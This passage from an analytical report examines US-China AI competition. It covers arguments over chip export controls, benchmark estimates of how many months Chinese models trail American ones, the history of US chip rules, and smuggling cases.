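4. *AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.* (Forecast.)
5. *Only well-enforced controls can keep China from getting millions of chips.* Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion, and Chinese chips will not compete soon. (Partly empirical, partly forecast.)
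6. *With the chips, China becomes one of two leading powers and may pull ahead militarily. Without them, the United States and its allies lead alone, perhaps for a long time, because AI will help build better AI.* (Conjecture.)
7. *The world is safer if democracies lead.* (Political judgement.)

He concludes that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

The claim about DeepSeek's cost can be checked roughly. Amodei compares V3 with American models from about a year earlier, so the usual fall in training costs would make it about four times cheaper. He also judges V3 to be worse by a factor of about two, so its expected cost is about an eighth of theirs. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that was $40 million, an eighth is $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported. But only Anthropic knows the real figure, and the factor of two comes from Amodei, whose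 company competes with DeepSeek.

He argues convincingly that cheaper training does not make chips less important, because rivals can adopt the same methods. If training becomes four times cheaper for everyone, a lab with a million chips still has twenty times as much effective compute as one with 50,000. The argument is weaker where customers, or an army, need only a certain level of capability, because the lab with fewer chips will eventually reach it.

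One of Amodei's forecasts has held up badly. He thought several companies could match o1 only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". By 2026 several Chinese labs were selling strong reasoning models. He had judged DeepSeek's V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, and in May 2026 his company said the American lead was "at least several months", so the gap has not clearly widened. This does not refute the case for export controls, which Amodei had always made conditional on good enforcement, but defenders of the controls need evidence that evasion, rather than Chinese skill, kept the gap small.

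The argument is weakest where it moves from chips to world order. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. Amodei himself wrote that it was unclear whether a world with a single leading power would last.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia's Jensen Huang drew the opposite conclusion about trade. In Taipei in May 2025, he argued that the controls had failed, citing a fall in his company's share of the Chinese market from 95 to 50 percent. Later that month he told investors that China already had AI, and that the question was whether it would run on American technology.

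The case for selling American chips to China depends on software as much as on the chips themselves. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to another maker's chips is difficult, as DeepSeek reportedly found with Huawei's. A Chinese lab that cannot buy Nvidia chips has a reason to switch anyway. Huawei then gains a customer, money for research, and engineers who improve its software, and it can later sell the improved product abroad. David Sacks, whom President Trump had put in charge of AI policy, judged American success by whether most of the world used American chips and models. He favoured selling China less powerful chips over leaving the whole market to Huawei.

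Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk's interviewer that Nvidia's argument was "probably correct" over 10 to 15 years, but he thought it irrelevant because the decisive period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when very powerful AI will arrive. Delaying China by a few years matters more than Huawei's later strength if that AI is close, but otherwise the United States may be giving up a market and building up a competitor for little gain.

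Both sides can cite figures on Huawei. Chan reported that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. Anthropic has cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures are compatible because Chan's cover only China, where Washington has barred Nvidia from selling its best products, while the analysis compares worldwide output.

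Sales also might not have kept Huawei weak. Beijing set its goal of leading in semiconductors in 2014, long before the chip controls, and could subsidise Huawei while buying from Nvidia. Selling only weaker chips, as Sacks wanted, works only within narrow limits. The chips must be good enough for Chinese developers to prefer them to Huawei's, but not good enough to help those developers catch up.

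### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 and their critics

By May 2026 Anthropic had to explain why Chinese models were still so close after more than three years of controls. Its paper *2028* (2026) argued that Chinese labs had the talent, energy and data but too little compute, and had kept up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models. If the United States stopped all this, the paper argued, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. That would give democracies time for safety work and more influence over Beijing.

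The empirical claim that Chinese labs are short of compute is well supported, including by their own executives. The claim that evasion and distillation explain most of their progress is also empirical, but much harder to establish. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovation in the Chinese labs' papers. The figure of 12 to 24 months is a forecast, and the belief that a large lead would make Beijing more cooperative is a guess about politics.

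Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but its other figures allow a rough check. It cites an estimate that tighter rules would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, while Chinese compute stays flat. Chinese labs would then match today's American models once methods were 11 times as efficient, after

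log 11 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

or about 21 months. If their compute also grew fivefold a year, as the largest training runs have done, their combined improvement would be twentyfold a year. The delay would shrink to log 11 / log 20 ≈ 0.8 years, or less than ten months. This assumes that both countries devote similar shares of their compute to their best models. On these numbers the target is within reach only if the controls slow the growth of Chinese compute, as well as keeping it below the American level.

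Anthropic warns in its introduction that without action China could catch up with and even overtake the United States. But in its second scenario, Chinese models in 2028 are "only a few months behind", roughly where Anthropic placed them in 2026. The main change is that China has put AI to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and its cheap models and data centres have spread abroad. Anthropic would reply that a few months will matter more as progress speeds up, but that is a further forecast.

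Anthropic thinks the countries compete on four fronts: the intelligence of their models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, but Chan disagrees. He says Chinese officials are less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI) than in cheap, efficient models and in AI for factories, hospitals and robots. He told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if computing power and the race to AGI decided everything. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

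Chan would keep selective controls but put most of the effort into electricity supply, American open-weight models and computing power for universities. His account fits official Chinese plans well. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and a government can change its aims when it sees what a rival has built.

Open weights are central to China's distribution strategy. Amodei argued in 2025 that they were mostly a red herring because customers cared about how strong a model was. He predicted that companies would stop giving models away once they needed profits. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models private. Two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights.

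In response to K3, Elly Rostoum argued in an opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis that China would reach advanced AI "sooner or later" and that controls could delay this by a few years at most. She says Washington should use its remaining advantage in chips to build faster, while also seeking rules that bind both sides, with testing standards, hotlines, agreed red lines and a way to verify compliance. She argues that this doesn't require the two governments to trust each other, because an AI catastrophe would harm both.

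But a handful of years is what Amodei wants. Rostoum's forecast weakens Amodei's case only if the lead is wasted or makes an agreement less likely. Amodei hopes American companies will use part of that lead for safety, but nothing forces them to, and they would still be racing one another. He answers that a single law can bind them all. But he also accepts that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone, which is the usual argument against such a law.

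### Commercial motives

The labs that warn about China would gain from many of the policies they recommend. Altman's op-ed asked for data centres and power plants, which OpenAI needed. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* also read the op-ed as suggesting that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) criticised the op-ed for falling short on safety. Anthropic wants the government to limit its Chinese competitors' access to chips, ban them from distilling American models and promote American AI abroad. In October 2025, in a quarrel over domestic AI rules, Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it.

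The timing counts somewhat in Amodei's favour. He proposed his coalition before Chinese models were serious competition, so he did not invent the argument in response to DeepSeek. Anthropic also accepted a loss of revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. An executive told the Financial Times that the loss would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The dispute over K3 was a better test of the companies' motives, because the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. A company that mainly wanted protection from cheap competitors should have welcomed the ban. According to CEPA, Anthropic opposed it and asked instead for curbs on large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models from any country. OpenAI signed an industry letter against the ban. Compulsory tests could still favour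 the closed labs, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop users from removing its safeguards.

Companies on the other side have financial interests too. Nvidia, which would profit directly from sales to China, signed the same letter, as did Microsoft, which earns money by hosting other companies' models. Outsiders can check some of the disputed claims, such as how many chips Huawei makes. To judge the scale of distillation, they depend much more on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which hold the account records.

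## Benchmark measurements of the gap between US and Chinese models

In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre placed a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier. In October a Bloomberg analyst put the gap at 3 percent. Chinese models improved over the summer, but the figures differ mainly because they measure different things. A percentage compares two test scores on one day, while a figure in months gives the age of the American model that a Chinese one has matched. Both kinds of estimate also depend on the choice of tests and Chinese model.

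### Epoch AI's index

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

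Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and measured how long ago the best American model at the time had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023.

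Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes a good worked example. In scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, K3 has 157.33 points. Moonshot released it on 16 July. On 5 March OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, with 156.49 points, and a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.55. American models therefore passed K3's level on 5 March:

5 March to 16 July = 133 days ≈ 4.4 months

The other route starts from the difference in points. The best American model in July was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 162.48. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so

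(162.48 − 157.33) / 14 ≈ 0.37 years ≈ 4.4 months

The exact agreement is partly luck. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap: comparing the Chinese model with the next American model above it, comparing it with the next one below, or fitting smooth lines through the scores. For K3, the next record-setting model above is GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a gap of 4.4 months. The next one below is GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, which gives 5.3 months. Epoch's trend line for American models reached K3's score around 10 February, which gives 5.1 months. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent range from Epoch of 154.7 to 159.7. The trend line crossed the lower value about seven months before K3's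 release and the upper value about three months before.

The gap can also change sharply from one day to the next. On 15 July the best Chinese model in Epoch's table was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and Epoch's rule gives a gap of 7.1 months. K3 reduced it to 4.4 months the next day. By 1 September it had risen to 5.9 months, because no Chinese model in the table had overtaken K3. People can therefore support the claim that China is catching up, or the opposite claim, by choosing whether to quote the gap just after a Chinese release or a few weeks later.

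The gap can shrink in months while growing in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged K3 to be at least four months behind and probably six, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". Epoch's scores support him. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored slightly below the original GPT-4, which was almost 14 months older. But it was only three points behind the best American model at the time, because the frontier was then rising by about 6 points a year. K3 was about four months behind its American rivals but scored five points lower. The older scores have wide error ranges, so this comparison is rough.

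Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag of open models behind closed ones closely approximates the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI put this lag at an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Under Epoch's lenient rule, an open model had caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of many recalculations of the index, each based on a random sample of the benchmark results. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which comes to about seven months at 14 points a year.

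### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two were "held-out" tests, whose questions developers should not have been able to train on. One was PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. In it, a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The other was a version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, that only a few outside organisations have seen.

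CAISI combined the results using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A plain average treats an easy question and a hard one alike. Item response theory instead estimates how difficult each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version CAISI used, the chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance. If θ is higher by one, the chance is 73 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

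CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5, then the best American model, scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, with odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5 would have odds of 14 to 1 and succeed about 93 percent of the time. (Odds are easy to confuse with probability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described 400 points as a tenfold increase in probability, which is impossible for any task that a model already solves more than a tenth of the time.)

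CAISI measured the gap in months by comparing V4 Pro with earlier American models. The closest in ability was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

The individual scores, in percent, show where V4 Pro lost ground:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
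| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro did slightly better in mathematics than Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. It was far behind in hacking, abstract reasoning and the unpublished software test. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so V4 Pro's single result in abstract reasoning counted as much as its three mathematics results combined. V4 Pro's hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

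CAISI and Epoch agree closely about V4 Pro. It scored 149.2 on the ECI, less than a point below GPT-5. But Epoch's rule gives a gap of only about five months on the day DeepSeek released V4 Pro, because Epoch measures from the best Chinese model, which was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That model scored 151.0, although the two models' error ranges overlap. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, so a model it hadn't evaluated could have been better.

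CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a gap of six months. The apparent fall from eight months may come partly from the change of tests, because the new evaluation had no abstract reasoning test, and this was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

### Cyber tests

Governments watch hacking ability closely because a capable model can help attackers as well as defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. It found recent open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. V4 Pro performed between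 GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November.

CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. The result is more credible because two governments reached it, although they work together and may overlook the same problems.

The gap is somewhat longer on tasks with many steps. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models were able to run any code they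 chose in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

The two institutes did not convert these results into a gap in months. K3's overall cyber score is based on the Chrome test alone, so its error range is wide. The institutes switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do. The public versions refuse more requests, so these scores overstate the difference in what an ordinary attacker could use.

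### Arena votes and percentages

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, measured the gap with votes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. Arena's ratings work like those of chess players, so the difference of 39 points gives an expected win rate:

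1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100, counting ties as half. The advantage is small, but Arena measures which answers people like. If most questions are easy for both models, or if voters can't tell which answer is correct, a model that is much better at difficult research will win few extra votes.

Stanford reported the same difference as 2.7 percent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4 percent, but the win rate would stay at 56 percent in both cases.

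The 3 percent figure from October has a better basis but is still easy to misread. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated it from LiveBench, which scores models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. These scores can be compared as percentages because zero has a real meaning on such a test, but the maximum is 100, so strong models bunch together near the top. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14 percent more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost. The figure also describes just one Chinese model, and only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

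### Disputes over the tests

V4 Pro looks much stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. CAISI reads DeepSeek's results as putting it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are about two months older, though DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months in reasoning. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so it can't have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them, but the selection could still happen to suit American models. OpenAI developed two of the nine, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, although V4 Pro did fairly well on both.

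Developers can also tune models to public tests by training on similar problems, or on the questions themselves. Epoch warns that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for public ones. CAISI's software results fit this explanation. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, but by 16 on the private PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public test and 19 on the private one.

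Besides tuning, another possible reason is that the Chinese models are worse at rewriting a whole tool, which is a different job from fixing a known bug. CAISI (2025) had already found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was strong in mathematics but weak at long practical tasks on public tests. The model scored 93 percent on one mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5, but 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 74. A drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check the questions or the marking.

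Another objection is that a US agency is evaluating America's rival. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and CAISI evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to. But it is unclear which result the agency would prefer, since a large gap would make American industry look good and a small one would strengthen the case for tougher controls. To make the tests fair, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used Z.ai's instructions to the model, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI's agreement with Epoch on V4 Pro and with UK AISI on GLM-5.2 is stronger evidence of fairness than any of these precautions.

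All the estimates depend on release dates, and labs sometimes hold models back. Epoch's earlier table gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of December 2024 and a release date of April 2025. Epoch dates OpenAI's o1 to 17 December 2024, but OpenAI had previewed it that September. By Epoch's rule and its latest scores, DeepSeek-R1 was about one month behind counting from the December date, and four months behind counting from the preview. Some strong models are also missing from the index. Epoch's September table has no score for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored 80 percent on PortBench, nearly 20 points above Opus 4.8.

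American labs probably hold back more than Chinese labs do, because they earn money from closed models and can use stronger ones privately. Epoch says leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, which would make the published gap smaller than the real one. Chinese labs also hold models back. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 to test the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Outside tests cannot compare the two countries' unreleased models.

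Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down depends on how long Chinese labs would take to reach today's American level. This can differ from the age of the American model they have already matched. Between R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese ECI score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, Chinese labs would take 5.2 months to make up K3's 5.15-point shortfall against Claude Fable 5, compared with 4.4 months at the American rate.

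Past catch-up times are more informative than a projection from two models. Nine American models set a new ECI record between December 2024 and early February 2026. Chinese labs took between 3.8 and 7.8 months to come within a point of each, or about six months on average. They took longest to catch up with GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. By 1 September 2026, no Chinese model in Epoch's table had come within a point of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then nearly six months old. The past average may not hold, because how quickly Chinese labs catch up will depend partly on their access to chips and to American models' outputs.

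### Readings from autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that combines benchmarks into its own index, ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). However, the article quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

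In his report of 5 October, Lea described the 3 percent gap as a record low, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. China Daily published the same figure four days later as evidence that a wider group of Chinese developers was catching up. Lea was more careful and warned that such rankings shift. The gap on LiveBench did narrow, but this shows only that Chinese models have caught up on that test. A gap near the top of a scale tends to shrink even when the leader is pulling away on harder tasks.

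In late November, Ahmed reported in Tom's Hardware that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47. The Chinese score was 28 percent lower, about nine times the percentage gap that Lea had found on LiveBench less than two months earlier. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since the summer, so its new scores cannot be compared with its summer scores to show that the gap has widened.

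Ahmed also reported that the Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind, but he did not say who had calculated the figure. He cited lower estimates of six to seven months from Epoch and three to six from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Epoch's rule would give a gap of roughly nine months for 27 November if K3 were still the best Chinese model, because GPT-5.4 Pro was almost nine months old by then. But Chinese labs have released newer models since K3, including V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, and either could shorten the gap. An estimate of about six months is much better supported, and the evidence that the gap has recently widened is still weak.

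## US chip export rules and how they were evaded

US rules on chip sales have changed at least once a year since 2022, so whether a Chinese model is evidence for or against the controls depends on which rules applied when its developer got the chips.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the A100, then the standard chip for training AI models, or the forthcoming H100. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule restricting exports to China of chips that reached both a threshold for processing power and one for the speed of their links to other chips. The rule also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China's advanced factories.

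BIS now calls its measure of processing power total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs 16-bit operations at half that speed, which gives the same TPP.

The 2022 rule restricted chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both thresholds. Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either figure, so it cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. They did AI calculations as fast as the originals.

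BIS (2023) closed this gap with a revision that took effect on 17 November 2023, but in late October the government had already ordered Nvidia to stop the sales. The revision dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each stayed under the TPP limit.

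Nvidia again designed a chip to fit. Below 4,800, a data-centre chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

and it falls just short of both tests. By TPP, it would take about 13,700 H20s to equal the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3.

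The H20 was better than its TPP suggests, because neither measure counted memory. Its memory was larger and faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 therefore worked well for serving finished models and for reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model spends much of its training time generating answers. BIS had written its limits for large pre-training runs, but R1 showed in January 2025 how much developers could gain from later stages of training.

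### What DeepSeek could lawfully buy

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | until August 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | never |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | spring 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | early 2024 to April 2025 |
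| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | never |

DeepSeek trained V3 in the second half of 2024, about a year after Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China in October 2023. The controls restrict sales and transfers, so a Chinese company may keep using chips it bought lawfully. If DeepSeek bought its H800s before the ban, neither it nor Nvidia broke the rules. No public record shows when it bought them.

V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that BIS drew the 2022 thresholds badly, but we can learn little from them about the stricter limits that followed. Stricter thresholds in 2022 might not have stopped DeepSeek, however. DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its Fire-Flyer computing cluster described about 10,000 A100s, with a combined TPP of about 50 million, compared with 32 million for the H800s that trained V3. By that measure, DeepSeek had enough processing power before the first restrictions, though the older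 chips would have been much harder to use because they cannot do the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that V3 relied on and DeepSeek had connected them through slower links.

Models that needed more compute than their developers could have stockpiled are a better test of the controls, but it is harder to establish where their chips came from. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on H800s. In February 2026 Reuters quoted a senior US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation that Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. The official did not explain how the government knew. If the claim is true, that model is evidence of poor enforcement but provides little evidence of how a Chinese lab fares without the best chips.

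### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion Rule

Chinese companies can also design their own AI chips, and the Biden administration issued two rules at the end of its term to make this harder. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls that December to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. This hurt Huawei, which depended on foreign memory, more than Nvidia's Chinese customers. However, Chinese companies had had more than two years since the first chip rule to stockpile memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the rule also gave exporters eight new "red flags", signs that a buyer may be hiding where the goods will end up.

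The second rule concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a part made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. Reuters reported that the design matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, another Chinese company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) then required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless it met one of the rule's conditions for overturning that presumption, such as having a designer that BIS had approved.

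That same week, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared it to wartime rationing. Close American allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national quotas. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year would have been exempt, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

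Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline. Nvidia and its competitor AMD had argued that the limits would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration's promised replacement took 18 months to arrive. Because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, nobody can say how much worldwide quotas would have slowed Chinese labs.

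### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. This covered the feature that the 2023 thresholds had missed, but the restriction lasted only three months. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. The arrangement was hard to reconcile with the security case for the ban, because paying the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a Chinese lab.

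Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Regulators summoned Nvidia over allegations that the H20 had hidden access features, which the company denied, and pressed large technology companies to explain why they did not buy Chinese chips instead.

President Trump made a much larger concession in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect the following January. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now judges each application separately. Under the rule, an exporter may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it sells in the United States, and must check both the buyer and anyone who will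 use the chips remotely.

The change made a large difference to performance per chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that it could narrow the gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best one available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These figures match the ratios of the TPP of Nvidia's B300, roughly 56,000, to that of the H20 and the H200 respectively. They compare single chips, but China's total compute also depends on how many chips Nvidia sells there, which both Washington and Beijing can limit.

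In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese customs officials had been told not to let Nvidia's H200 chips into the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. By the end of the month the government had reportedly approved a first batch for a few large companies. A Chinese lab may therefore lack H200s because of its own government's policy, in which case a slowdown at that lab would not show that the American controls work.

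### Smuggled servers and shell buyers

In November 2025, US prosecutors in Florida charged four people with illegally exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China. The group allegedly bought the chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which according to the indictment never took part in a property deal, and sent 400 A100s to China through other countries. Investigators stopped two later shipments, one of which consisted of 50 H200s.

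A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to a larger scheme, which prosecutors announced in December 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork about the goods and their destination. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "Sandkyan". The announcement came the same day Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

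The biggest case involves Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged one of its co-founders and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked many of them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors say the men diverted at least $510 million worth of servers over a few weeks in spring 2025. They did not charge Supermicro itself.

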